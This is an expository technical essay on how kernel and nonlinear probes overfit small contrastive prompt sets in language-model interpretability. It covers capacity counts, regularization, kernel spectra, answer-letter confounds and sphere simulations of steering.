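# Overfitting when nonlinear methods are fitted to small sets of contrastive prompts

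## Contrastive prompt sets, kernels and what overfitting means here

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it produces a word, and interpretability researchers study those numbers to learn how the model works. To study one concept, such as refusal or honesty, they often write a few hundred prompts in two groups that differ in that concept, record the numbers for each prompt, and fit a rule that separates the groups. The simplest rules are linear and use a single direction. Kernel methods and small neural networks fit curved rules, which can capture structure that a linear rule misses. But with a few hundred prompts and thousands of numbers per prompt, a curved rule can also overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the sample.

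### From a question to a vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) give a typical item from a set of behaviour questions published by the AI company Anthropic in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak less formally and with more slang. Option A is yes and option B is no. The set concerns corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or change, so A matches the behaviour. Researchers make two prompts from the item. Both contain the question and both options, but one ends with the letter A and the other with B. These two prompts form a contrastive pair, and a collection of such pairs is a contrastive prompt set.

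Each prompt then goes through the model. Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers, and after each layer it holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). The vector at one layer and one token is an activation. Panickssery and colleagues record it at the answer letter, the one place where the two prompts differ. Subtracting the activation for the non-matching answer from the activation for the matching one gives a difference vector for the pair, and the average over all n pairs is the difference-in-means:

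v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(questionᵢ, matching answer) − a(questionᵢ, other answer)]

Averaging each group first and then subtracting gives the same vector, as Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. In steering, researchers add v to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. They also use v as a classifier. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses v as its probe direction, but to measure accuracy it first corrects v for how activations spread within each group. It then scores each activation along the corrected direction and sets the threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores.

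Contrastive prompt sets are small. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 200 to 300 examples per attribute in the original behaviour evaluations. Panickssery and colleagues had 290 pairs for corrigibility and between 360 and 1,000 for six other behaviours, plus 50 test questions for each. Braun fitted each vector on 250 samples. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Activations have 2,048 entries in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the smaller of the two models that Raval and colleagues steered, and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. With 256 prompts and 4,096 entries, there are sixteen times as many entries as prompts. Pairing makes the effective sample even smaller, because the two prompts in a pair share nearly all their text. The 580 activations from 290 pairs are closer to 290 independent observations.

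### Probes, kernels and the Gram matrix

A probe is a classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) defines a linear probe as one that answers "yes" when w·x + b is above zero, where x is the activation and the probe learns the weights w and the offset b. Hai and Li measure its performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

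A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two vectors are. It equals the inner product φ(x)·φ(y), where φ is a map from the vectors to a larger space of features. A method that needs only inner products can therefore work in the larger space without computing φ.

| Kernel | Formula | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | k(x, y) = x·y | none |
| Polynomial | k(x, y) = (x·y + c)^p | degree p, constant c |
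| Radial basis function (RBF) | k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) | bandwidth σ |

The bandwidth σ is the distance over which the RBF kernel treats two points as similar. Abdullaev and colleagues set it to the median distance between pairs of points in their sample, a common default. If σ is far too small, the kernel treats each point as similar only to itself.

The kernel values between all pairs of n training points form an n-by-n table, the Gram matrix K. *Kernel methods in machine learning*, by Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, describes kernel methods as building the fitted function from kernel terms. In practice, the function is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), so the fit has n weights however large the feature space is. Kernel ridge regression chooses the weights by minimising the squared error on the training labels plus λ times a regularization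 penalty on the size of f. The solution is α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where y lists the labels and I is the identity matrix. With an RBF kernel, distinct training points and λ = 0, the function reproduces every training label exactly, including any wrong ones.

Kernel PCA uses the same table without labels. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. Kernel PCA does the same in the feature space, using the leading eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix. With a kernel of degree 1, it is equivalent to ordinary PCA. Raval and colleagues use degrees 2 and 3 to steer models along curves. Because kernel PCA doesn't use the labels, it cannot memorise them, but it can still fit an accidental bend in a small cloud.

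### A disc inside a ring

Suppose two equally large classes of points lie in a plane. One fills a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, and the other is spread evenly along a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. Both classes average to the origin, so the difference-in-means is the zero vector. Scoring the points by their position along any direction gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, because both classes are spread symmetrically around zero. The best dividing line passes close to the edge of the disc and classifies about 70 per cent of the points correctly, including nearly all of the disc and about 40 per cent of the circle.

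The polynomial kernel with p = 2 and c = 1 is (x·y + 1)². Multiplying it out gives a feature space with six coordinates: 1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², √2x₁x₂ and x₂². A linear rule in that space can put equal weight on x₁² and x₂² and none on the others. Their sum is the squared distance from the origin, which is at most 1 in the disc and 9 on the ring, so a threshold of 4 separates the classes perfectly. Abdullaev and colleagues make the general point that a linear kernel has no signal when two classes share a centre, while an RBF kernel can in principle distinguish any two different distributions.

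The extra features make overfitting easier. A degree-2 rule can fit any labeling of six points in the plane, even a random one, unless all six lie on one conic curve. A straight line can do this for at most three points. In 4,096 dimensions, a degree-2 kernel has about 8.4 million features, but even a linear rule can fit random labels on 4,097 points in general position. At the sample sizes above, a perfect score on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that a rule, linear or nonlinear, will generalize. Degree, bandwidth and regularization determine which of the many rules that fit the training prompts perfectly is selected.

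### Why researchers look for curves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order around a circle. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B calendar sums, such as which day falls two days after Monday, and moved the activation for the day to another point on the circle while setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the entire activation, which is good evidence that the models use the circle.

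It is weaker evidence for curved classifiers, although both Raval and colleagues and Abdullaev and colleagues cite it in support of nonlinear steering. Engels and colleagues explain in a footnote that their circles are linear in one sense, since each lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions. They reject the idea that one dimension is enough. Their probe for the circle is a linear map with two outputs. Because they had only 49 weekday prompts, they first reduced the activations to five principal components to avoid overfitting. A straight line can also separate any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend, from the rest of the circle. Within that plane, a curved boundary is needed only when a class alternates around the circle or sits inside it.

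The other, practical motive is that steering with a single vector works well for some behaviours and badly for others. Across 36 behaviour sets, Braun found steering more reliable when the difference vectors of individual pairs point in similar directions, and concluded that it fails when one direction approximates the behaviour poorly. That may be right, but the differences would also be scattered if a prompt set were noisy or mixed several behaviours together, and a kernel would fix neither problem.

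### Three claims that one score can seem to support

Suppose a kernel probe reaches an AUC of 0.95 on prompts that played no part in the fit. The modest interpretation is that the classifier will do about as well on further prompts from the same source. For this claim, overfitting appears as a gap between the training score and the score on held-out data. Held-out data are enough to expose it if they are kept separate from both training and model selection. A researcher who tries a dozen combinations of kernel, degree and penalty on the held-out data and reports the best score breaks that separation. Nested cross-validation addresses this problem. Splitting a contrastive pair between the training and test data also breaks the separation, and a grouped split prevents this by keeping the two halves together.

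A transfer claim is the stronger claim that the classifier works on prompts of another kind, such as open conversation when the training set had multiple-choice questions. The kernel formulas show how an overfitted curve can fail badly on such prompts. Far from all training points, every RBF similarity falls towards zero, so the score carries almost no information about the new prompt. A degree-3 polynomial has the opposite problem, since doubling the length of an activation multiplies its highest-order terms by eight. Linear methods have trouble with transfer too. Braun cites work by Tan and colleagues in which difference-in-means vectors often generalised poorly to small changes in the prompt.

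A probe can score lower on new material without having overfitted. Hai and Li describe a probe for gender that reaches an AUC of 1.0 on sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but 0.70 on a corpus in which about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute. They show that if only a fraction α of sentences carries a demographic marker, and those sentences separate perfectly, the best possible AUC is α² + 2α(1 − α) + (1 − α)²/2, which is 0.755 for α = 0.3. Most of the fall from 1.0 therefore comes from missing information, which no kernel could recover under their assumptions.

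The boldest reading is that the model's own representation has the same shape as the fitted classifier. Researchers make this inference quite casually. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) treats the gap in performance between a small neural probe and a linear one as a measure of how nonlinear the encoding is. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applies a similar test to a language model's answers to medical questions, where a substantially better score from a neural probe would mean that a linear direction does not fully capture the truth signal. But the gap also depends on how well each probe's regularization suits the sample.

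A classifier's perfect score shows that a representation contains the information, but it doesn't establish the representation's geometry, because many geometries make the same information available. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated networks whose inputs depended on two known variables. Once a network with random, untrained weights was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables from it as well as from a trained network. But when the variables were used to predict the networks' features, they accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the random network and 99 per cent in a network trained with strong regularization. Their main experiments concern vision models and linear probes, but the same reasoning applies to kernels.

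Overfitting can undermine a claim about shape without lowering held-out accuracy, because many curves agree where the data lie and differ only in the gaps. For example, Engels and colleagues reported that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation on the weekday circle towards the previous day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven average weekday activations and moved the model's activation along it at an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Clock times did shift activations along the circle, but by 6.3 degrees at most, against 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them about as much. Moving along the curve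 had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The seven points and their order are real, but the arcs between them came from the curve-fitting.

### Why a confound is a different problem

A confound is a second difference between the two groups of prompts that is correlated with the concept. Panickssery and colleagues point to one in their own format, where activations always separate by whether the answer letter was A or B. Suppose A is the matching answer in a fraction q of the pairs. Each difference vector then contains the behaviour plus or minus a letter component, and in the average the letter component has weight 2q − 1. If the matching letter is random, this weight is zero apart from chance variation, which is typically about 0.06 in size with 290 pairs and shrinks as pairs are added. If A always matches, the weight is 1 regardless of the number of pairs. More questions of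 the same kind therefore reduce the chance variation, as they reduce overfitting generally, but they leave the confound in place and only make its estimate more precise. Held-out questions don't reveal the confound because they share it.

Balancing the answer letters protects a linear probe better than a nonlinear one. Suppose x₁ is the answer letter and x₂ is the layout of the question, meaning which letter stands next to the matching option, each coded as +1 or −1. The label is their product. If an activation contains x₁ and x₂ in separate directions, no weighted sum of them gives the label when the letters are balanced. A degree-2 kernel includes the product x₁x₂ among its features, so it can compute the label whether or not the model represents the behaviour. A probe with this kernel would beat a linear one on held-out questions. Neither a larger set nor stricter regularization would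 reliably reveal that it relies on the letter and layout, but prompts in another format, such as free-text answers without letters, could.

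## What theory says about a few hundred points in thousands of dimensions

If each of n prompts gets one of two labels, there are 2ⁿ possible labelings. The more of these a method can fit without error, the more easily it fits labels assigned by coin toss, and the less a perfect fit to the real labels proves.

### Counting the labelings a hyperplane can fit

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the count for linear rules. The theorem now carries Cover's name, although the 1964 report credits several earlier proofs. If a rule has m adjustable weights and the n points are in general position, the number of labelings that it can fit perfectly is

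S(n, m) = 2 [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, m−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. General position means that any m or fewer of the points are linearly independent, so there are no accidental alignments. A hyperplane with an offset in d dimensions has m = d + 1 weights.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If a hyperplane that produces a given labeling of the existing points can pass through the new point, a slight shift puts the new point on either side, so that labeling becomes two. Otherwise, it remains one. Forcing the hyperplane through the new point uses up one weight, so S(n+1, m) = S(n, m) + S(n, m−1), and applying this recurrence repeatedly gives the sum.

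With 300 points in 2,048 dimensions, the sum includes every possible term, and S equals 2³⁰⁰, the number of possible labelings. A linear probe can therefore fit 300 prompts perfectly whether their labels are right, wrong or random, so its training accuracy is uninformative.

Cover also calculated the probability that a new point is ambiguous, meaning that two hyperplanes that both fit the training data perfectly put it on different sides. Averaged over the labelings that the rule can fit, this probability is S(n, m−1) / S(n, m). For 300 points in 2,048 dimensions it is 1, so a perfect fit does not determine the label of any new point, and the choice among the perfect hyperplanes must depend on something else.

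The position changes if the researcher first reduces the activations to 20 principal components. The table applies Cover's formula to 300 points.

| Rule | Weights | Random labelings it can fit | New points left ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2,048 entries | 2,049 | all | all |
| Linear, 20 components | 21 | about 7 in 10⁶⁰ | about 7% |
| Degree 2, 20 components | 231 | all but about 1 in 3 × 10²¹ | nearly all |
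| Degree 3, 20 components | 1,771 | all | all |

If 300 prompts were labeled by coin toss, a linear rule in 20 components would essentially never separate them perfectly, so perfect separation is evidence that the labels are related to the components. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) notes that the formula is an upper limit for any set of points, so this result doesn't depend on general position. Perfect separation by a quadratic rule provides almost none of this evidence. Cover put the natural capacity of a rule at two points per weight, where exactly half of all labelings are separable. For 300 points, that is 150 weights. The linear rule in 20 components has far fewer weights than this, and the quadratic rule has far more.

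These figures are for random labels. Cover did not account for the fact that real classes tend to cluster, which makes the true labeling much easier to fit than a typical one. The count also shows only whether some hyperplane could separate the labels.

Difference-in-means also overfits, even though it doesn't search for a hyperplane that fits the data. Suppose each of n = 300 activations has d = 2,048 independent random entries with standard deviation σ, and a researcher splits the activations at random into two groups of 150. The squared distance between the group averages is about 4dσ²/n, so the averages lie about 5.2σ apart. Each group has a standard deviation of only about σ along the line joining the averages, so the training AUC is about 0.9999, while the AUC on new points is 0.5. With 20 entries per activation, the averages lie about 0.5σ apart and the training AUC is about 0.64.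 Hai and Li estimate the distance between two groups with cross-fitting to avoid this inflation, which they put at order d/n.

### Polynomial features and the span of the training points

Cover extended the count to any surface whose equation is linear in its coefficients, which includes all polynomial surfaces. A polynomial of degree p in d variables has C(d+p, p) coefficients. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) counts them as the ways to pick p factors, with repeats allowed, from the d variables and the constant 1, which supplies the terms of lower degree. For d = 2,048, there are 2,100,225 coefficients at degree 2 and 1,435,853,825 at degree 3.

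A kernel method fitted to 300 prompts has only 300 free numbers. Its weight vector w is the sum of a part in the span of the training points' feature vectors φ(xᵢ) and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part adds nothing to any training score but makes w longer. A penalty on the length of w therefore removes it, leaving w = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), with one coefficient αᵢ per prompt. Choosing the shortest w that fits the training data has the same effect without a penalty.

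Three hundred free numbers are still enough to reproduce 300 labels, so this restriction doesn't prevent overfitting, but it does limit how much of the model's true rule a fit can recover. Suppose the true rule is a quadratic whose weight vector has no special relation to the sample, and all features have the same scale. On average, the span of 300 points contains 300/2,100,225 of the squared length of the true weight vector, or about one part in 7,000. A kernel fit could still score perfectly on the training prompts, but almost none of that score would come from the true rule.

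### Regularization and effective degrees of freedom

With penalty λ, kernel ridge regression gives the fitted values K(K + λI)⁻¹y. Along each eigenvector of the Gram matrix K, with eigenvalue μ, the fit keeps a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the labels' component and discards the rest. The sum of these fractions is the effective degrees of freedom:

df(λ) = Σ μ/(μ + λ)

When all eigenvalues are positive, df equals n at λ = 0 and falls towards zero as λ grows. The next table compares two Gram matrices for 300 points, both with eigenvalues that add up to 300.

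| λ | 300 eigenvalues of 1 | 20 eigenvalues of 14 and 280 of 1/14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 297 | 266 |
| 0.1 | 273 | 137 |
| 1 | 150 | 37 |
| 10 | 27 | 14 |

When 20 directions dominate, a penalty of λ = 1 keeps 93 per cent of the fit along each of them and 7 per cent along each of the others. When all the eigenvalues are equal, any penalty shrinks the fit by the same factor in every direction, so every training prompt stays on the correct side of zero even at λ = 10. A strongly regularized model can therefore still reach perfect training accuracy on random labels.

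The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the kernel. If x·y is 9 for a typical pair of points, the kernel (x·y + 1)^p equals 10 at degree 1, 100 at degree 2 and 1,000 at degree 3. Raising the degree at a fixed λ therefore also weakens the penalty roughly tenfold at each step, and any difference in results may come from the weaker penalty rather than from curvature. Comparing degrees at equal df, or tuning λ separately for each, avoids the problem.

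A penalty on length can succeed where Cover's count seems to leave no hope, because what matters is the margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest points. Hai and Li give an error bound for linear probes with no term for the number of dimensions. If the activations fit in a ball of radius ρ and the weight vector has length at most Λ, then with probability 1 − δ the error rate on new data is at most

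training error + 2Λρ/√n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

where the training error also counts points that fall inside the margin. With 300 prompts and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.235. The whole bound drops below 0.5, the error rate of guessing, only if Λρ is less than about 2.3. The margin 1/Λ must then exceed 43 per cent of the radius. For 300 perpendicular points with random labels, Λρ is about 17 and the bound is useless, as it should be. So a wide margin is real evidence of generalization and a perfect score with a narrow one is not, although at this sample size the guarantee is loose even for good probes.

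*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests a penalty on a single steering vector with 4,096 entries, trained for Llama 3 8B on 10 examples of a task. The penalty pushes individual entries, and the blocks of entries that belong to each attention head, towards zero. It raised the share of exactly correct answers from 0.504 to 0.795 for English–French translation, but only from 0.314 to 0.349 for synonyms. The vector adds a constant shift, so even a method with no curvature can overfit in this way if it has too many free entries. The uneven gains fit the view that a penalty helps most when its assumption, here that few entries matter, suits the task.

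### Why many kernels become nearly linear

With the median-distance bandwidth that Abdullaev and colleagues use, two points at the median distance have an RBF similarity of exp(−1/2), or 0.61. In high dimensions, nearly all pairs can have a similarity close to this value. If activations have 2,048 independent coordinates of equal variance, the standard deviation of their squared distances is only about 3 per cent of the average, and about 95 per cent of the off-diagonal entries in the Gram matrix fall between 0.59 and 0.63. With 20 such coordinates, the range is roughly 0.44 to 0.83.

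The Gram matrix therefore has ones on the diagonal and roughly 0.61 everywhere else. Every prompt is about equally similar to every other, so a fit can use only the small variations around 0.61. A bandwidth of a tenth of the median distance would be worse, because the typical similarity would be exp(−50), about 2 × 10⁻²², and the fit would memorise each prompt separately.

El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, worked out what the small variations contain. For a smooth kernel of the form f(x·y/d), when n and d are both large and of similar size, the Gram matrix approaches

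K ≈ a·11ᵀ + f′(0)·XXᵀ/d + v·I

The first term adds a constant to every entry, the second is a rescaled Gram matrix of a linear kernel, and the third adds a constant v to the diagonal, so no nonlinear term remains.

The kernel f(t) = (1 + t)² shows how this happens. If the entries of x and y have variance 1 and d is 2,048, then t = x·y/d is typically about ±0.022 for two different points. The linear term 2t is about ±0.044, and the quadratic term t² is about 0.0005. The quadratic terms could still add up across the 90,000 entries of the matrix, and much of El Karoui's proof is devoted to showing that they amount to a constant. On the diagonal, t is about 1 and the kernel is about 4. The constant and linear terms account for 3 of this, and the remaining 1 is v.

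El Karoui proves a similar result for kernels that depend on distance, with additional terms for the length of each point. For an RBF kernel with the median-distance bandwidth, the diagonal value of 1 is then the sum of about 0.61 from the constant, 0.30 from the linear part and 0.09 from the identity term. The identity term has the same effect as adding 0.09 to λ, so the almost linear regression is still regularized when λ is set to zero.

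An RBF probe and a linear probe may therefore score the same because the representation is linear, or because the RBF probe could only behave like a linear one. If the RBF probe scores higher, the cause may be the hidden penalty of 0.09 rather than nonlinear structure in the activations. A fair comparison needs a linear probe with its own well-chosen penalty.

The approximation rests on strong assumptions. El Karoui requires that the variance not grow with d in any direction, and that the points be mixtures of independent random entries. El Karoui notes that such points lie close to a sphere and are almost perpendicular to one another, which may not be true of real data. A researcher can check this by plotting the lengths of the centred activations and the angles between them. The kernel's smoothness matters less, since *The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (2012) extends the result to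 rougher kernels.

### How many prompts each degree needs

*Linearized Two-Layers Neural Networks in High Dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) studies what a kernel method can learn from n points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, when the kernel depends only on inner products between points. If n is well above d^k and well below d^(k+1), kernel ridge regression learns the part of the target function that a polynomial of degree k can express and essentially nothing of the rest, whatever the ridge penalty λ.

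The theorem describes limits as d grows, so it gives orders of magnitude, not exact thresholds. In 2,048 dimensions, a general linear function needs thousands of prompts, a quadratic one millions and a cubic one billions, so a contrastive set of 300 is too small even for the linear function. In 20 dimensions, the figures are about 20, 400 and 8,000, so 300 prompts are plenty for a linear function and borderline for a quadratic one. A set of 300 is enough for a general quadratic in up to about 17 dimensions and a general cubic in up to about 7.

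Even a simple target is hard to learn from 300 prompts when the data vary equally in all 2,048 directions. The product of answer letter and question layout, described earlier as a confound, involves only two directions, but a degree-2 kernel also has about two million other products and squares of the same size. The kernel does not favor the right one, and 300 prompts are too few to identify it. It could therefore fit the training labels without learning the confound or the concept.

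*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), by the same four researchers, relaxes the assumption of an even spread. It gives a few directions a larger variance than the rest and makes the target depend only on those. The required sample size then depends on an effective dimension, which is the larger of the number of strong directions and d divided by the ratio of strong to weak variance. With 20 strong directions, each with 100 times the variance of a weak one, the effective dimension is about 20 even though d is 2,048. If letter and layout are among the strong directions, as they could well be in multiple-choice prompts, a quadratic kernel may still be able to fit their product with a few hundred prompts.

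### Kernel PCA on new prompts

The directions that kernel PCA finds depend partly on chance variation among the training points. In ordinary PCA on n points in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, the largest sample variance approaches (1 + √(d/n))², a known result that El Karoui reviews. With d = 2,048 and n = 300, this is about 13. New points have variance 1 along the same direction, so their coordinates along it are typically 3.6 times smaller than those of the training points.

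Abrahamsen and Hansen (2011), in *A Cure for Variance Inflation in High Dimensional Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, showed that kernel PCA has the same fault. A point's coordinate on a component is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points. For a training point, those similarities are a row of the Gram matrix and include its similarity to itself, which is 1. A new point has no such term, so if all its similarities are close to 0.61, and the weights add up to zero as centring requires, its coordinate is close to zero on every component. As a result, the training prompts seem to spread out along a curve while new prompts cluster near the middle.

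This matters for the steering method of Raval and colleagues, which uses kernel PCA coordinates. A path that is sensible for the training activations may start in the wrong place for a new activation. Abrahamsen and Hansen correct this by rescaling the coordinates of new points so that their distribution matches that of the training points. Rescaling corrects the spread, but a direction that arose by chance is still spurious. Inflation is small when the leading component is far above the noise, so comparing the spread of training and held-out coordinates is also a quick test of whether the component is real.

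### If activations lie near a low-dimensional surface

The main objection to the pessimistic results above is that activations don't fill their 2,048 dimensions. Text varies in a limited number of ways, and a contrastive set varies in fewer still, so the points may lie near a low-dimensional surface. If they do, d in those results should be the dimension of that surface rather than 2,048.

The reply is only partly right about Cover's count. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) agree that general position usually fails for low-dimensional data, and they derive new counts. For data made up of several pieces, they find that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans linearly. For a flat piece, this number equals its dimension. A curve has only one dimension, but if it spans all 2,048, a hyperplane can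 still fit any labeling of 300 points on it. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't limit overfitting by itself. Any noise outside the surface also restores general position, so a hyperplane can again fit any labeling of the 300 points.

Low-dimensional structure in the data is a stronger objection to the claim that kernel methods become nearly linear. *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) considers points made up of a low-dimensional signal and noise of similar total size, spread thinly over many dimensions. For kernels based on inner products, including polynomial ones, the Gram matrix approaches the one that the signal alone would give. The RBF kernel also recovers the leading eigenvectors of the signal's matrix, but it underestimates their eigenvalues. With the bandwidth set to the median distance, the eigenvalues shrink by about 22 per cent if noise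 accounts for half of the typical squared distance. Kernel PCA could then find a real curve despite the 2,048 dimensions. *Learning Low-Dimensional Nonlinear Structures from High-Dimensional Noisy Data* (2022) shows that recovery is guaranteed when the noise variance summed over all dimensions is small compared with the summed variance of the signal. Noise with a variance of only 0.01 per entry adds up to about 20 over 2,048 entries.

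El Karoui's favorable result for the RBF kernel requires the noise to have about the same length at every point. If some prompts have much noisier activations than others, the kernel multiplies each similarity by a factor that depends on how noisy the two points are, and the eigenvectors no longer match those of the signal. Inner-product kernels are less affected, because the noise in two different points is nearly perpendicular and adds almost nothing to x·y. This is a reason to try a polynomial kernel as well as an RBF kernel when activation lengths vary a lot.

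A second reply is that fits that reproduce every training label sometimes still generalize well. Liang and Rakhlin (2020), in *Just Interpolate*, explain this for kernels partly through the identity term in El Karoui's approximation, which regularizes the fit even when λ is zero. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, give conditions under which linear rules generalize this way. The data need a few strong directions that carry the signal and many weak ones that can absorb the noise.

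Suppose 20 directions have variance 1, another 2,028 have variance 0.01, and the true rule uses only the first 20. The shortest weight vector that fits 300 noisy labels exactly keeps about 94 per cent of the true rule. Fitting the noise adds error on new points, with a variance of about a fifth of the label noise variance. This error is small because the method fits the noise mostly through the low-variance directions, along which new points differ little. If all 2,048 directions have equal variance, the same method still fits all 300 labels exactly but keeps only about 15 per cent of the true rule.

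The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the variance falls off from one direction to the next, and on whether the concept lies in the high-variance directions. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix show how quickly the variance falls off. They are more informative here than a measured intrinsic dimension, which later comparisons of probes report, because a twisted curve can have a low intrinsic dimension and a slowly falling spectrum. But the eigenvalues can't show where the concept lies. Topic, length and format may take up the 20 strongest components while the concept is in the hundredth. Reducing the data to 20 components would then limit overfitting but miss the concept, and keeping all the components would let the probe fit any labels again.

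None of these theorems assumes that prompts come in near-duplicate pairs, and pairing changes the results. Suppose the two halves of each pair lie at a fifth of the median distance. With the median bandwidth their similarity is 0.98, so the training point most similar to each prompt is its partner, which has the opposite label. If the difference vectors of 150 pairs point in unrelated directions, the Gram matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.02 along the pattern of labels, and a penalty of 0.1 removes 83 per cent of the fit. If the vectors all point the same way, the eigenvalue is about 1.8 and the same penalty removes 5 per cent. So even a moderate penalty on a paired set favours differences that recur across pairs over those peculiar to single pairs. But a recurring difference may still be a confound, and difference-in-means already finds a single shared direction without a kernel.

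## Tests where the right answer is known

The theorems above make assumptions about how activations are distributed, and nobody knows how closely real activations follow them. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a method on cases where they know the right answer. They can simulate data with a shape they have chosen, or run a null control, where the structure the method looks for is absent.

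### Two simulations on spheres

Raval and colleagues simulated activations to test kernel PCA steering. They put two classes on separate patches of a sphere, mapped the sphere linearly at random into 512 dimensions, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sphere's radius was 10/κ, where κ is a curvature setting between 0.1 and 20. They then moved points towards the positive class with a steering strength α between 0 and 20, either in a straight line along the difference-in-means or along a path in kernel PCA space.

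For each combination of κ and α, they measured how far the moved points were from the centre of the positive class. Kernel PCA matched or beat the straight line in 72.9 per cent of the combinations. They also measured the distance to the nearest training points, which shows how far a moved point is from the surface. On this measure the two methods performed alike when κ was below 2. The straight line became much worse when κ was above about 8, and when κ was above 10, the points moved by kernel PCA were only about a third as far away as those moved along the straight line.

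Hai and Li also simulated two classes on a sphere, but they found no advantage for nonlinear methods. They compared a linear probe with an RBF support vector machine (a kernel classifier that favours wide margins) and a neural network with 64 hidden units. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between the classes, which is shorter than the distance along the surface. In theory, this difference should lower its AUC by an amount that a nonlinear probe could recover. In every setting where the predicted loss was above 0.02, neither nonlinear probe scored higher than the linear probe. Hai and Li also built an oracle that used the true sphere and class centres, moving each point to the nearest place on the sphere and scoring it by distance along the surface. In one setting, the oracle reached an AUC of 0.934 and the linear probe reached 0.933.

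Noise explains part of the disagreement. Both studies include a sphere of radius 0.5, at κ = 20 for Raval and colleagues and κ = 4 for Hai and Li, who define κ differently. Raval and colleagues use noise of 0.01, or 2 per cent of the radius before the map into 512 dimensions. Hai and Li's formula for the linear AUC implies noise of about 0.47 in each direction, nearly as large as the radius. Noise of that size pushes a point so far from the sphere that the nearest point on the surface is a poor estimate of where it started.

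Sample size matters less for the missing gain. The oracle used no training data, so more training points could not have helped the probes beat it. A small sample can explain only why the nonlinear probes sometimes did worse than the linear one. Raval and colleagues used low noise, so the points lie almost exactly in the few dimensions that the sphere occupies, and a modest sample may be enough to learn the curve.

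The largest difference is in what counts as success. Hai and Li classified points, and a flat boundary is the best one for two round patches of equal size. A point on a sphere that is closer to one centre along the surface is also closer to it in a straight line, so the boundary between the two patches is a plane. The test therefore can't show how methods perform on classes that need a curved boundary, such as the disc inside a ring, but it does show how much flexibility hurts classification when the right answer is linear.

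Another of Hai and Li's simulations shows the same loss in performance. They mixed two groups with uninformative points, which limits any classifier's AUC, as described earlier. Across 12 settings, the linear probe exceeded the limit by at most 0.016, which is within chance variation. The RBF probe was always at least 0.005 below the limit, and the neural probe at least 0.015 below.

Raval and colleagues moved points instead of classifying them. Curvature matters for this task even without noise, because a long straight step leaves the surface. But their comparison also favours kernel PCA for reasons unrelated to curvature. The range of α stayed the same while the sphere shrank, so a given straight step was 200 times longer relative to the radius at κ = 20 than at κ = 0.1. A step that long would overshoot a small flat patch too. Kernel PCA was protected from overshooting because, in the simulation,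 Raval and colleagues rebuilt each steered point as a weighted average of training points, which stays within the region those points span however large α is.

A degree-1 kernel with the same reconstruction would have the same protection. Comparing it with degrees 2 and 3, each at its best α, would show how much the curve contributes. The distance to the class centre is also an odd target, because the centre of a curved patch lies inside the sphere. A method that sent every point there would score perfectly but produce points unlike any in the data. The simulation is good evidence that kernel PCA steering keeps points near a curved surface when noise is low, but it only weakly supports the claim that the kernel is the reason.

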